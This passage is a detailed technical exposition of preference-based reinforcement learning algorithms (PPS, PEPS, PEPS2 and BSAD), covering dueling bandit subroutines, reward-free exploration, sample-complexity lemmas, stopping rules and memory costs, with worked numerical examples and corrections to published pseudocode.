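Xu and colleagues built PPS on this basis, with a dueling bandit algorithm in place of the estimated values. PPS assumes a simulator that can start in any state, take any action and draw the next state. The inputs are a dueling bandit algorithm 𝓜, an accuracy ε₁, a maximum number N of comparisons per state and an allowed failure probability δ. The procedure is as follows:

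1. Fill the policy π̂ with random actions.
2. Go through the steps from last to first, and through the states of each step one at a time.
3. In state s, start a run of 𝓜 with the A actions as arms, accuracy ε₁ and failure probability δ/S.
4. Get two actions a and a′ from 𝓜. Start the simulator in s, take a, and follow π̂ to the end of the episode. Start again in s and do the same with a′.
5. Show the person both partial trajectories and pass the answer to 𝓜. Repeat from line 4, up to N times.
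6. If 𝓜 has finished, enter the action it returns into π̂ for state s.

(The printed pseudocode starts 𝓜 anew for every comparison, which would throw away all earlier answers. PEPS, the version without a simulator, starts it once per state, and PPS clearly needs to do the same.)

If 𝓜 runs out of comparisons, the random action from line 1 stays in place, so N has to be large enough for 𝓜 to finish. 𝓜 can be any dueling bandit algorithm that returns, with the required probability, an action that wins against every other action with probability at least 1/2 − ε₁. Xu and colleagues mention Beat the Mean, KNOCKOUT and OPT-Maximize, some of which need further assumptions about the preferences. Each of the S runs fails with probability at most δ/S, so the probability that at least one of them fails is at most δ.

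PPS never estimates a reward, a value or a transition probability. With 10 states at each of 5 steps, it solves 50 small contests.

### Why small errors only add up

PPS allows 𝓜 to return an action slightly worse than the best one. This could be a problem because, as the two-step example shows, an error at a later step can change the answer at an earlier one. Xu and colleagues use the performance difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, to show that the total loss is at most the sum of the losses at each step.

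The lemma follows from a series of mixed policies. The first is π̂ itself. The second takes the first action from π⋆ and the rest from π̂, the third takes the first two actions from π⋆, and so on until the last one is π⋆. Two neighbours in this series differ only in the action at a single step h. Before that step both follow π⋆, so they reach the same states with the same probabilities, and after it both follow π̂. The difference in value between them is therefore the average of

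Qₕ^π̂(sₕ, π⋆ₕ(sₕ)) − Vₕ^π̂(sₕ)

over the states sₕ that π⋆ reaches at step h. Adding up all H differences gives the total loss:

V⋆(s₀) − V^π̂(s₀) = Σₕ E[ Qₕ^π̂(sₕ, π⋆ₕ(sₕ)) − Vₕ^π̂(sₕ) ]

Every term compares two actions in the same state, both followed by π̂. PPS asks the person to make these same comparisons. The action from π⋆ is no better than the best action for this continuation, and 𝓜 guarantees that the best action beats the chosen one by a margin of at most ε₁. Assuming the margin is at least C₀ times the difference in value, each term is at most ε₁/C₀. PPS sets ε₁ = C₀ε/H, so each term is at most ε/H and the H terms sum to at most ε.

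The failed run in the two-step example shows how the terms work. The learner goes right, earns 3, and would take the action paying 0 if it ever got to L. The optimal policy passes through the start and then L:

| State | Optimal action, then π̂ | π̂ from this state | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 (left, then the wrong action) | 3 | −3 |
| L | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | | 2 |

The total matches the actual loss of 5 − 3. The term for the start is negative because going right was the better choice given what the learner would have done in L. The error is entirely in L, where 𝓜 should not have accepted an action that loses 5.

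Suppose an episode has 5 steps and the policy may fall short of the optimal value by at most 0.1. This allows a loss of 0.02 at each state. If C₀ = 0.5, the largest value possible for a linear link when trajectory rewards range from 0 to 1, the margin ε₁ is 0.01. A chosen action may then lose to the best one in at most 51% of comparisons, so 𝓜 must distinguish 51% from anything higher. If the episode were twice as long, the margin would be half as large.

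PSDP's guarantee comes from the same sum, but includes a penalty for the mismatch between the guessed state distribution and the state distribution of the policy PSDP is compared with. PPS avoids this penalty by solving every state to the same accuracy, so it doesn't matter which states π⋆ visits.

The argument requires rewards that add up over steps, so that changing the action at step h changes the score of the whole trajectory by the same amount as the score of its ending. BSAD allows trajectory rewards that aren't sums over steps. It handles later errors differently, by requiring every later action to be exactly optimal before it moves to an earlier step.

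### RUCB, the source of BSAD's duelling rule

PPS leaves the choice of dueling bandit algorithm open. BSAD uses a modified version of Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB). Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues introduced RUCB in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2014) for tasks such as choosing between ranking methods for a search engine. RUCB assumes only that the preferences have a Condorcet winner.

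It keeps a record of every pair of arms. If arm i has won wᵢⱼ of its nᵢⱼ comparisons with arm j, its upper confidence bound against j after t rounds is

uᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ/nᵢⱼ + √(α · ln t / nᵢⱼ)

where α is a constant above 1/2. The first part is the observed win rate. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the two arms meet more often, so the bound is an optimistic but still plausible estimate of i's chance of winning. An arm's bound against itself is 1/2.

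In each round, RUCB first finds the arms that could still be the Condorcet winner, meaning those whose upper bound is at least 1/2 against every other arm. It draws a champion from these, even if there is little evidence for that arm so far. It then picks as challenger the arm with the highest upper bound against the champion, which is the arm that might plausibly beat it most often. The person compares the two, and RUCB records the result.

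Zoghi and colleagues designed RUCB to keep regret low over an unlimited number of rounds, which explains two of its features. First, it stores a favourite arm and makes it champion half the time when several arms are still candidates. Second, it can choose the champion as its own challenger. Comparing an arm with itself gives no information, but it causes no regret if the arm is the best one. Once no other arm has a plausible chance of beating the best arm, RUCB compares that arm with itself more and more often.

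Zhang and colleagues adapted RUCB to identification and called the result B-RUCB. It has no favourite and draws the candidate (their name for the champion) uniformly from the actions still possible, much as Zoghi and colleagues did in a 2013 preprint. The candidate cannot be its own challenger. The bonus is √(ι/n), where n is again the number of comparisons between the two actions and ι grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, so a smaller allowed error probability widens the confidence bounds. RUCB does not use δ. The remaining changes are that each comparison uses two batches of trajectories and that a confidence test can end the duels, whereas RUCB runs until a preset round or forever.

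Here is a round of B-RUCB with three actions, using invented records and ι = 4 to keep the arithmetic simple. Action a has won 80 of 100 comparisons with b and 40 of 64 with c, while b and c have each won 8 of 16. The bonuses are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.5, which gives these upper bounds:

| Action | Against a | Against b | Against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| b | 0.40 | – | 1.00 |
| c | 0.63 | 1.00 | – |

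Action b is no longer a candidate, because even its optimistic bound against a is below 1/2. B-RUCB therefore draws a or c. If it draws a, the challenger is c, whose bound of 0.63 is higher than b's 0.40. If it draws c, the challenger is b rather than a, even though b can't be the best action. Actions b and c have been compared only 16 times, so b might still beat c more than half the time, which would eliminate c as well.

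RUCB picks a champion at random if no arm qualifies. B-RUCB has no such rule. Zhang and colleagues show that it doesn't need one as long as the true win probabilities lie within their confidence bounds, because the optimal action then has an upper bound of at least 1/2 against every other action and so remains a candidate.

### BSAD's main loop

BSAD has no simulator, so it can't start an episode in the state it wants to study. It works on one step at a time, beginning with l = H, and each episode has two parts:

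- From step 1 to step l − 1, BSAD chooses actions that lead it to states it has rarely visited. It uses an artificial bonus for this, not the person's answers.
- At step l it arrives in some state s. B-RUCB chooses the action there, and the learner follows the actions it has already settled from step l + 1 to the end.

B-RUCB keeps a visit counter for each state. At the first visit it draws a candidate, and it takes this action on each of the first M visits. It then picks a challenger and takes that action on each of the next M. Each time, it stores the partial trajectory from s to the end of the episode. After 2M visits the person sees both batches and says which is better on average, B-RUCB updates the record for the two actions, and the next visit starts a new duel. (Read literally, the printed test on the counter gives the last of the 2M visits to the candidate. With M = 1 the challenger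 would never act at all. The analysis assumes M trajectories on each side.)

The visits to a state don't have to be consecutive. Suppose M = 7 and the learner reaches one state in nine out of ten episodes and another in the tenth. The first state yields a comparison about every 16 episodes and the second about every 140, so the person may answer many questions about the first before getting one about the second. Between comparisons, both states have partly filled batches.

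BSAD can combine trajectories from distant episodes in one batch because the continuation policy does not change while BSAD works on step l. All trajectories in a batch therefore come from the same distribution, even if hundreds of episodes separate them. Exploration keeps changing, so the path to s may differ between visits, but this does not affect the batch because each stored trajectory starts at s.

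After each episode, BSAD checks whether every state at step l has an action that beats all others with sufficient confidence. If so, it stores these actions, resets the exploration bonuses and moves to step l − 1. It returns the policy once it has finished step 1.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this works one step at a time, starting from the last step as the algorithm does. At the last step, a partial trajectory is a single state and action with a fixed reward, so a person who never errs always gives the same answer, and the learner can't settle on the wrong action. At any earlier step, they assume that all later actions are correct. The share of comparisons an action has won against a rival is then an unbiased estimate of its true probability of beating that rival, and the chance that the confidence bounds lead the learner to choose the wrong action is a small fraction of δ. Summing these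 chances over all steps, states and pairs of actions gives a total failure probability on the order of δ.

The proof never uses the Bellman equation, which doesn't hold for general trajectory rewards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may depend less on that equation than on the existence of one policy that is optimal from every state. Their result supports this for finding the best policy in a small table of states. If BSAD chooses a wrong action, it can't correct it, because the loop never returns to a later step. Comparisons at all earlier steps then use the wrong continuation, as in the two-step example.

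### What the method demands

Both algorithms need people to compare two endings that begin in the same state. This is natural for a chatbot, where a rater can read one opening followed by two different continuations. It is harder for a drone, whose exact position and speed may never occur twice. PPS avoids this problem if the simulator can restore a state. BSAD can't avoid it, and its batches never fill if states don't recur. The designer would have to treat similar positions as one state, but the best action in that state might then differ between visits.

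Both also store a separate decision for each state. BSAD keeps a win count for every pair of actions in every state of the current step, and a comparison in one state doesn't affect the decision in any other. In chess or conversation, most states would never receive a comparison. Xu and colleagues leave problems too large for a table to future work. PSDP could handle some of them by fitting one rule to many states, but it used the weights that comparisons don't directly provide.

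Settling later steps first has drawbacks too. The learner must find the best action in R before it can rule out going there. It also settles the first decision last, so if people stop answering halfway through the two-step example, it will have found the best actions in L and R but won't have determined whether to go left or right.

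## Reaching every state often enough to compare its actions

Without the simulator that PPS relies on, the learner can compare a state's actions only in episodes that reach that state, and it has no reward to guide it there. Random actions may rarely reach it. Suppose a state lies at the end of a corridor of 20 steps, and at each step one of two actions leads onward while the other leads out. A learner acting at random reaches that state about once in a million episodes, even though choosing the right action at each step would reach it every time.

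Other states are hard to reach whatever the learner does. The reach probability measures this. It is the highest probability with which any policy arrives in state s at step h:

pₕ(s) = max over π of Pr(sₕ = s when following π)

The end of the corridor has a reach probability of 1. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one state that even the best policy reaches only once in a million episodes, and another that no policy can reach. At best, a learner can visit each state about as often as the best policy for reaching it would. PEPS and BSAD both aim for this through what Jin and colleagues call reward-free exploration, which replaces the task's reward with an artificial bonus.

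### PEPS: one target state at a time

PEPS picks a target state and sets a reward of 1 for arriving there and 0 for everything else. A policy's expected reward is then the probability that it reaches the target, and the highest value any policy can achieve is the target's reach probability. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore learn to reach the target. No person needs to supply this reward, because the learner observes which state it is in.

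Xu and colleagues use the EULER algorithm to reach each target state. Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, based it on the principle of optimism. EULER estimates the transition probabilities from past episodes. For every state and action, it computes an upper bound on future reward by adding a bonus for uncertainty to an estimate, and it follows the actions with the highest bounds. If these actions turn out not to lead to the target, their bounds fall. EULER also keeps a lower bound for each state and adds a larger bonus where the two bounds are far apart.

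For a target state s at step h, one pass of PEPS goes as follows:

1. PEPS starts a new run of EULER with a budget of N₀ episodes, and a new run of the dueling bandit algorithm 𝓜, which names two actions a and a′.
2. In each episode, the learner follows EULER's current policy up to step h and reports the path and the artificial reward back to EULER.
3. If the learner has arrived in s, it takes a and then follows the continuation policy π̂. On its next arrival it takes a′ instead.
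4. After two arrivals, the person compares the two partial trajectories. 𝓜 receives the answer and names the next pair of actions.
5. The pass ends when 𝓜 has finished or the budget has run out. If 𝓜 has finished, its action goes into π̂. Otherwise the random starting action stays, as in PPS.

(The printed pseudocode keeps the old pair of trajectories after a comparison. PEPS clearly has to discard them before collecting the next pair.)

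An episode that reaches a state other than the target at step h helps EULER but yields no comparison. A version of PEPS for a fixed number of episodes instead runs a duel in whichever state the learner reaches.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for all but the rarest states, the learner reaches the state at least half as often as it would have by using the best policy for reaching it from the start, provided N₀ is large enough. For a state with a reach probability of 0.3, 10,000 episodes would then give at least 1,500 visits and 750 comparisons. The proof bounds the number of missed arrivals, which is EULER's regret under the artificial reward. If p is the reach probability, the bound has one term that grows like √(p·S·A·H·N₀) and another that hardly grows with N₀. Because p is under the root, the first term falls below a fixed share of the p·N₀ possible arrivals once N₀ is of the order S·A·H/p.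 If the term grew like √(S·A·H·N₀) instead, N₀ would have to be of the order S·A·H/p², which is 100 times as many episodes for a state with p = 0.01.

Xu and colleagues take this p from a theorem by Zanette and Brunskill, but they misdescribe the quantity in the theorem as the value of the optimal policy. It is actually the largest variance, over all states and actions, of the reward and the value of the next state. This variance can be large even when the target is hard to reach. Suppose the learner can enter some state in at most one episode in a hundred, and the best action there leads to the target half the time. The variance at that state is 0.25, but the probability of reaching the target through it is at most 0.005. The step therefore needs a separate argument. Jin and colleagues use EULER with the same artificial reward and obtain guarantees that do depend on the reach probability.

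### PEPS2: finding the way first

PEPS learns how to reach a state and compares actions there in the same episodes. Xu and colleagues also describe a two-phase variant, PEPS2. In the first phase, PEPS2 runs EULER for each state and stores a policy for reaching it, then runs that policy many times and counts how often it arrives. The policy might reach the state only half as often as the best one, so PEPS2 doubles the observed frequency and adds a margin for sampling error. The result, p̂(s), is very likely at least as large as the true reach probability. In the second phase, PEPS2 works backwards through the steps as before, using the stored policies to reach each state.

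Knowing p̂(s) lets PEPS2 decide how accurate the duel in each state has to be. For a dueling bandit algorithm whose comparisons grow with the inverse square of the accuracy, it sets

ε(s) = ε / (4·√(p̂(s)·S·H))

A state with p̂(s) = 0.01 gets a tolerance ten times as wide as that of a state the learner can always reach, so it needs about a hundredth of the comparisons. It also gets about a hundredth of the visits, so both states take roughly the same number of episodes. The wide tolerance is safe because a mistake in a state lowers the policy's value only in episodes that reach that state.

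PEPS can achieve the same balance in one phase if 𝓜 can start without a target accuracy and return its best action when the episodes run out. Beat the Mean can do this. KNOCKOUT and OPT-Maximize can't, but PEPS2 accommodates them.

Both versions repeat a lot of work because each run of EULER learns the transition probabilities from scratch. With 10 states at each of 5 steps, they run it 50 times. Jin and colleagues also run EULER once for every state at every step, and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes their bound's loose dependence on H to this one-at-a-time approach. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) still uses EULER this way, solving S × H separate problems in a warm-up phase.

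### BSAD: one table for all the states of a step

BSAD explores for all the states of a step at once. It adapts UCBZero, a form of Q-learning that drops the reward and keeps only the exploration bonuses. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) introduced UCBZero for a learner that explores once and then uses the data for many tasks. The paper calculates that one run can learn to reach every state at every step with only a factor of log(S·H) more episodes, whereas separate runs of EULER need S·H times as many.

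Let l be the step whose actions BSAD is currently comparing. For each earlier step h, BSAD keeps a table Jₕ(s, a), which starts at 1 everywhere and measures how much unexplored territory an action may lead to. The learner always takes the action with the highest entry. When this takes it from s to s′, it updates the entry it has just used:

Jₕ(s, a) ← (1 − αₜ) · Jₕ(s, a) + αₜ · [Wₕ₊₁(s′) + 2βₜ]

Here t is the number of times the learner has taken a in s at step h. The terms work like this:

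- Wₕ₊₁(s′) is the highest entry for the next state, capped at 1. It carries bonuses back from later steps, one step per visit.
- βₜ = √(Hι/t) is a bonus for the action itself, where ι is a logarithmic factor. It shrinks as the learner repeats the action.
- αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t) is the weight of the latest visit. It equals 1 on the first visit, which erases the starting value. With H = 5, the hundredth visit has a weight of about 0.057, nearly six times what it would have in a plain average. Recent visits deserve more weight because the later entries have changed since the early ones.

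At step l itself, where the duels take place, BSAD sets W to √(Hι/n) for a state that the learner has visited n times, again capped at 1. States with few visits have large bonuses, and the update passes these back towards the start. (Read literally, the printed loop replaces this bonus with the starting value of 1 before using it, which would leave the learner unable to tell neglected states from familiar ones. The analysis uses the shrinking bonus.)

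Suppose the learner has visited state L 1,000 times and state R 10 times. If Hι were 2.5, their bonuses would be 0.05 and 0.5. Going left always leads to L. Going right leads to R one time in ten and otherwise to L, so the average bonus ahead is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095

This is nearly twice the 0.05 for going left. If we ignore the bonuses for the two actions themselves, the learner will go right as long as R has fewer visits than L.

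Zhang and colleagues gave BSAD smaller bonuses than UCBZero's, which contain H³ instead of H, and capped its values at 1 instead of H. UCBZero needs the larger bonuses and cap because its data must later support estimates of rewards that can add up to H, while BSAD only needs to reach each state. Because BSAD resets its table for every step, it too has to relearn how to reach states.

### How many episodes a visit takes

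Lemma 3 in Zhang and colleagues converts the number of visits a state needs into a number of episodes. Suppose a state s at step l has reach probability p, and the learner has visited it n times in the K episodes spent on this step so far. The proof compares two bounds on W₁, the learner's estimate at the start of an episode of the bonus ahead.

The first is a lower bound. If an action at step l − 1 leads to s with probability q, its entry is at least about q times the bonus at s. The extra term 2βₜ offsets sampling error in the observed next states. Applying this bound backward one step at a time, with the best action at each step, gives W₁ ≥ p·√(Hι/n). The bonus at s was larger in earlier episodes, so the total of W₁ over all K episodes is at least K·p·√(Hι/n).

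The upper bound comes from the fact that visits use up bonuses. The sum 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√m is less than 2√m. The total is largest when the K episodes are spread evenly over the S·A pairs of state and action, and each step then contributes on the order of √(S·A·H·ι·K). There are l steps, so for some constant C

K·p·√(Hι/n) ≤ C·l·√(S·A·H·ι·K)

Squaring both sides and cancelling H, ι and one K gives the lemma:

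K ≤ C²·S·A·l²·n / p²

This relation holds with high probability once K is large enough that the cap and some smaller terms don't matter. Zhang, Ma and Singla had earlier proved the same relation for UCBZero, with the full episode length H in place of l.

The table illustrates this for a state at step 5 that needs 1,000 visits, in an environment with 10 states and 2 actions. The middle column gives the average number of episodes needed by a learner that already knows the best way to reach the state. The last column leaves out the constant C², which Zhang and colleagues do not specify.

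| Reach probability | Already knowing the way, n/p | Lemma 3, S·A·l²·n/p² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 50 million |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 5 billion |

At a reach probability of 0.01, the lemma's bound is 50,000 times the number of episodes necessary. A factor of S·A·l² = 500 applies to every state. The remaining factor of 100 comes from squaring p, which EULER's guarantee avoids. These are upper bounds, and BSAD may need far fewer episodes. A learner that could reach any of the ten states at will would still need ten episodes to visit each once, compared with the lemma's bound of 500.

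EULER also needs many episodes. For the same state, its guarantee gives 1,000 visits in 200,000 episodes, but only after a start-up period. In Xu and colleagues' bound, this period is on the order of S²·A·H²/p episodes, which is 12.5 million with 50 states in total, before constants and logarithmic factors. PEPS uses these episodes for one target state, whereas Lemma 3 covers all the states of a step with a single set of episodes.

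A bonus that shrinks faster might narrow the gap. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, Ménard and colleagues improved on earlier reward-free methods in 2020 with a bonus that shrinks like 1/n. BSAD still uses the older bonus, which shrinks like 1/√n.

### States that almost never come up

PEPS can choose the wrong action in rare states and still stay within its error tolerance ε. Its analysis sets aside states whose reach probability is below ε/(2S) under every policy, a threshold of 0.001 for 50 states and ε = 0.1. Values lie between 0 and 1, so even the worst action in such a state loses at most 1 in value from there. All S states together can then lower the policy's value by at most ε/2, which leaves the other half of the tolerance for errors elsewhere. PEPS doesn't have to identify the rare states, because it moves on from each one when the budget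 for that state runs out, even if 𝓜 hasn't finished.

Jin and colleagues use the same idea with a threshold of ε/(2SH²). Their threshold is lower because they allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, so a mistake can reduce the total reward by up to H, and because they count S states at each of H steps.

BSAD needs a clear winner among the actions in every state before it moves on from a step, so the rarest state determines how long the step takes. If a state comes up once in a million episodes at best, 1,000 visits take about a billion episodes. If a state can't come up at all, BSAD never stops. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every state has a positive probability of being reached at every step, but this assumption fails even in simple problems. On a 4 × 4 grid where the learner starts in the top-left corner and moves right or down, it can occupy only two of the 16 cells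 after one move. BSAD would never finish that step unless the designer listed the possible states for each step beforehand.

This follows from the goal of exact identification, which allows no wrong actions, even in rare states. A weaker goal, finding a policy that is exactly optimal from the start of the episode, would require correct actions only in the states that the optimal policy visits. But a learner that works backwards can't save effort this way, because it can't identify those states until it has determined the optimal action at the first step, which it does last.

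A designer who needs only an ε-optimal policy might add a cut-off to BSAD. By Lemma 3, a state with few visits after very many episodes must have a low reach probability, so the learner could leave its best action undecided and lose little expected reward. Zhang and colleagues do not include such a rule.

### Memory

Zhang and colleagues say that with S states and A actions, BSAD's memory use grows as S·A² and PEPS's as S²·A². For 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 100,000 numbers for BSAD and 100 million for PEPS. BSAD stores A² win counts for each state, and its exploration table adds one entry per state and action at each step. PEPS needs more memory because EULER stores an estimated probability for every combination of state, action and next state. But that takes S²·A numbers, or 10 million in this example, so the figure for PEPS looks too high by a factor of A. EULER also recomputes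 its bounds for the whole table before each episode, while BSAD changes one entry per step.

The figure for BSAD leaves out the partly filled batches, which can hold up to 2M partial trajectories per state. For 1,000 states and 5 steps, these batches contain at most 70,000 state-action pairs when M = 7, but up to about 12 million when M = 1,220, the batch size from the general formula for the jackpot example. With that batch size, BSAD would need about as much memory as EULER's transition model.

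## When to stop comparing and move one step earlier

After each comparison, the learner either requests another or settles on an action. If it settles too early, it may choose a wrong action, which then distorts the comparisons at every earlier step. Waiting longer than necessary wastes comparisons and episodes.

### The test for a winner

BSAD keeps a record for each pair of actions in a state. If action a has won a share σ̂(a, a′) of its N comparisons with a′, the learner declares a best once

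σ̂(a, a′) − √(ι/N) ≥ 1/2 for every rival a′

Here ι = c · ln(SAHk/δ), where k is the number of episodes spent on the current step and c is a constant. B-RUCB adds the width √(ι/N) to the win rate when it looks for actions that might still be best. The stopping rule subtracts it, so an action passes only if even a pessimistic estimate gives it at least half of its comparisons with each rival. (Read literally, the printed test also includes a's comparison with itself, which never takes place, so no action could pass. The proofs leave it out.)

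Suppose there are 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, with δ = 0.05 and c = 1. After 10,000 episodes, ι is about 16.8. Either running 100 times as many episodes or making δ 100 times smaller would raise it only to 21.4. The table shows how many comparisons an action needs in order to pass against one rival, assuming its observed win rate equals its true win rate.

| Win rate | Comparisons needed | With ι = 16.8 |
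|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 10,000ι | 168,000 |
| 0.57 | 204ι | 3,400 |
| 0.81 | 10.4ι | 175 |
| 1 | 4ι | 68 |

The last row applies to the final step of the episode, where error-free answers never vary. One comparison would reveal the better action, but the rule still requires 68. With M = 16, each question would show the person 32 trajectories, all copies of the same two state-action pairs. A designer who trusted the 0–1 link could ask once per rival and show one trajectory on each side, but the repetition is useful when people make mistakes.

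BSAD can't move to an earlier step until every state has an action that passes. Until then, the published algorithm keeps comparing actions even in states that already have one. Suppose M = 7 and there are two states, one that the learner reaches in 90% of episodes and one that it reaches in the other 10%. If each state needs 68 comparisons, the rarer one needs 9,520 episodes, and by then the person has answered 612 questions about the common one, 544 more than necessary. Fixing a state's action the first time it passes would avoid those extra questions. The correctness proof would still hold, because it covers every moment at which an action might pass.

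### Why a wrong action rarely passes

Suppose a wrong action ã passes the test. Then the lower end of its confidence interval against the optimal action a⋆ is at least 1/2. But a⋆ is the Condorcet winner, so ã's true chance of beating it is below 1/2, and the interval has failed to contain it. The learner therefore makes no mistake at a step where no interval fails, which is Lemma 5 in Zhang and colleagues. It remains to show that intervals rarely fail.

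One difficulty is that the learner checks the test after every episode. An ordinary 95% interval would fail sooner or later if someone checked it thousands of times. The ln k inside ι prevents this by widening the interval slightly as the episodes add up. With c = 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error in a given direction after n comparisons to (δ/(SAHn))². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, the total stays small however long the duel lasts. (Zhang and colleagues use a weaker form of the inequality and only ask that c be large enough.)

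The other difficulty is that a win rate measures the intended quantity only if all later actions are correct. Lemma 4 deals with this by sorting the possible failures according to the latest step at which one occurs:

Pr(some interval fails) = Σₕ Pr(an interval fails at step h, and none fails at a later step)

In each term, the intervals at all later steps hold, so by Lemma 5 the continuation policy is optimal. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the win rates at step h. The term for the last step is zero under the 0–1 link, but with noisy answers it would have the same form as the others.

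The sum of these terms is of order δ. In the example with 10 states, it is below 1 in 20,000, although δ = 0.05 allows 1 in 20, so the rule is much more conservative than necessary.

### Comparisons per pair and per state

The proof also limits how long a duel can last. The preference gap of action a, written Δ̄(a), is the probability that a⋆ beats a, minus 1/2. Until a state passes, B-RUCB compares a with a⋆ only while a's upper bound against a⋆ is at least 1/2. If a is the candidate, it must have such a bound to qualify. If a⋆ is the candidate, B-RUCB picks the challenger with the highest upper bound against a⋆, which must be at least 1/2 because otherwise a⋆ would already have passed.

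The true chance of a beating a⋆ is 1/2 − Δ̄(a), and while the intervals hold, the upper bound exceeds it by at most two widths. Therefore

1/2 − Δ̄(a) + 2√(ι/N) ≥ 1/2, which gives N ≤ 4ι/Δ̄(a)²

This is four times the number in the table, because it allows for a record as unlucky as the interval permits.

Suppose b and c are both inferior actions, with b as the candidate and c as the challenger. Because b is a candidate, the lower end of c's interval against b is at most 1/2. Because B-RUCB chose c as challenger, the upper end is at least as high as a⋆'s upper bound against b, which is at least 1/2 + Δ̄(b). The interval is two widths long and must span at least Δ̄(b), which again gives N ≤ 4ι/Δ̄(b)². When the roles are reversed, Δ̄(c) replaces Δ̄(b), so the smaller gap sets the limit. These bounds make up Lemma 6. They don't depend on the chance of b beating c, so they limit the number of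 comparisons even when the two actions are equally bad.

Lemma 2 adds up the pairs. With A actions there are A(A − 1)/2 of them, and each comparison takes 2M visits, so a state needs at most

4A(A − 1) · M · ι / Δ̄²

visits, where Δ̄ is the smallest preference gap in that state. For two actions, M = 16 and a win rate of 0.81, this comes to about 700 comparisons and 22,400 visits. If the record stays close to the true win rate, 175 comparisons and 5,600 visits are enough. (Zhang and colleagues also give a finer sum, which ranks the actions from smallest gap to largest and gives later ones more weight. The ranking should run the other way, because the actions with small gaps set the limit for most pairs. The overall bound of order A² is unaffected.)

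The known guarantee for finding a Condorcet winner has one term for each of the winner's rivals, so ten actions give 9 terms, compared with the 45 pairs in Lemma 2. Saad and colleagues match this guarantee with an algorithm that starts with a guessed budget and repeatedly eliminates the lowest-scoring eighth of the arms until one remains. It then checks whether the results prove that this arm is the winner, either because it beats every rival directly, as in BSAD's test, or because the eliminated arms lost clearly enough to other arms. If neither proof holds, the algorithm doubles the budget and starts again.

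Showing that an action loses to some other action can take far fewer comparisons than showing that it loses to the winner. In the environment that produced the cycle of three policies, batches of two make a₂ the winner, but a₂ beats a₀ in only 54% of comparisons, and BSAD's test needs about 700ι comparisons to confirm that it does. Action a₁ beats a₀ 64% of the time, so about 51ι comparisons between those two are enough to rule out a₀ as the Condorcet winner. Another 9ι comparisons rule out a₁ by showing that it loses to a₂.

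BSAD could use such evidence by stopping as soon as B-RUCB has only one candidate left. As long as the confidence intervals hold, the optimal action remains a candidate, so the only one left must be optimal. This rule would never stop later than BSAD's own. With large batches it would probably stop only slightly earlier, because the best action then tends to be the strongest opponent of every other action.

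The shortcut also depends more on a Condorcet winner existing. With single comparisons, the same three actions form a cycle, and a learner that stopped at the last remaining candidate could return any of them. BSAD's direct test would almost certainly never be satisfied, and B-RUCB would eventually run out of candidates, which at least makes the failure visible.

### Sharper tests from bandit research

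Zhang and colleagues modelled their test on confidence-interval rules for ordinary bandits, which stop when one arm's interval lies above all the others. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, note that no one had proved such rules optimal. Their method, Track-and-Stop, estimates what share of the draws each arm should receive and chooses arms to match those shares, occasionally forcing a draw from an arm that has been sampled too little.

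Its stopping rule uses likelihood ratios. For each rival of the leading arm, it compares how likely the data are if the leader is better with how likely they are if it isn't. With K arms and rewards of 0 or 1, it stops after t draws if the logarithm of this ratio exceeds ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) for every rival. As δ shrinks, the expected number of draws approaches a lower bound that holds for every method with the same reliability.

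The same idea applies to duels, where the learner would compare how well the observed win rate and a fair coin each explain the results. After N straight wins, the ratio of the two likelihoods is 2^N. The example with 10 states has 50 decisions, and each can go wrong in one way, so each can be allowed an error probability of 0.001. With a threshold derived from Garivier and Kaufmann's argument, 13 straight wins would settle a decision, compared with 68 under BSAD's rule. A record of 81% wins would take about 46 comparisons instead of 175. Even these numbers may be higher than necessary, since Garivier and Kaufmann found in simulations that thresholds lower than their theory allows were still too cautious.

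Similar methods exist for whole policies when the learner sees rewards. The algorithm in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* keeps a probability distribution over possible environments. It draws environments from this distribution and stops when its current policy is optimal in a long enough run of draws. For small δ, it also reaches the lower bound on the number of episodes. Unlike BSAD, it has to estimate the rewards and transition probabilities.

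### Preset accuracy, fixed length and fixed budget

PEPS needs only an ε-optimal policy, so it can stop comparing before it finds the best action. In one version, the designer gives the dueling bandit algorithm 𝓜 a target margin of C₀ε/(2H) for every state. This is half the margin of PPS, because the other half of the tolerance is reserved for states that are hard to reach. With H = 5 steps, ε = 0.1 and C₀ = 0.5, the margin is 0.005. The number of comparisons in the guarantee scales with 1/margin², which is 40,000 here.

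BSAD can stop far sooner than PEPS when the choice is easy. With a preference gap of 0.31, it needs about 10ι comparisons. The advantage reverses when two actions are almost equally good. With a gap of 0.001, BSAD needs about 1,000,000ι comparisons, while PEPS may return either action. Zhang and colleagues say PEPS explores for a fixed time, but with a preset accuracy it ends a state's run early if 𝓜 finishes. Xu and colleagues' bounds do not account for this early stopping.

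In another version, 𝓜 has no target and uses all N₀ episodes for each state. Every arrival contributes to a comparison, and 𝓜 continues making comparisons even after the result is clear. Judging by the leading terms of the bounds, this version needs fewer steps by a factor of H/ε and more comparisons by a factor of S/H. With S = 50 states in total, H = 5 steps per episode and ε = 0.1, these factors are 50 and 10. But both step bounds also include a term for EULER's start-up steps, which is larger than either leading term at these values. This version therefore saves almost no steps and still needs the extra comparisons.

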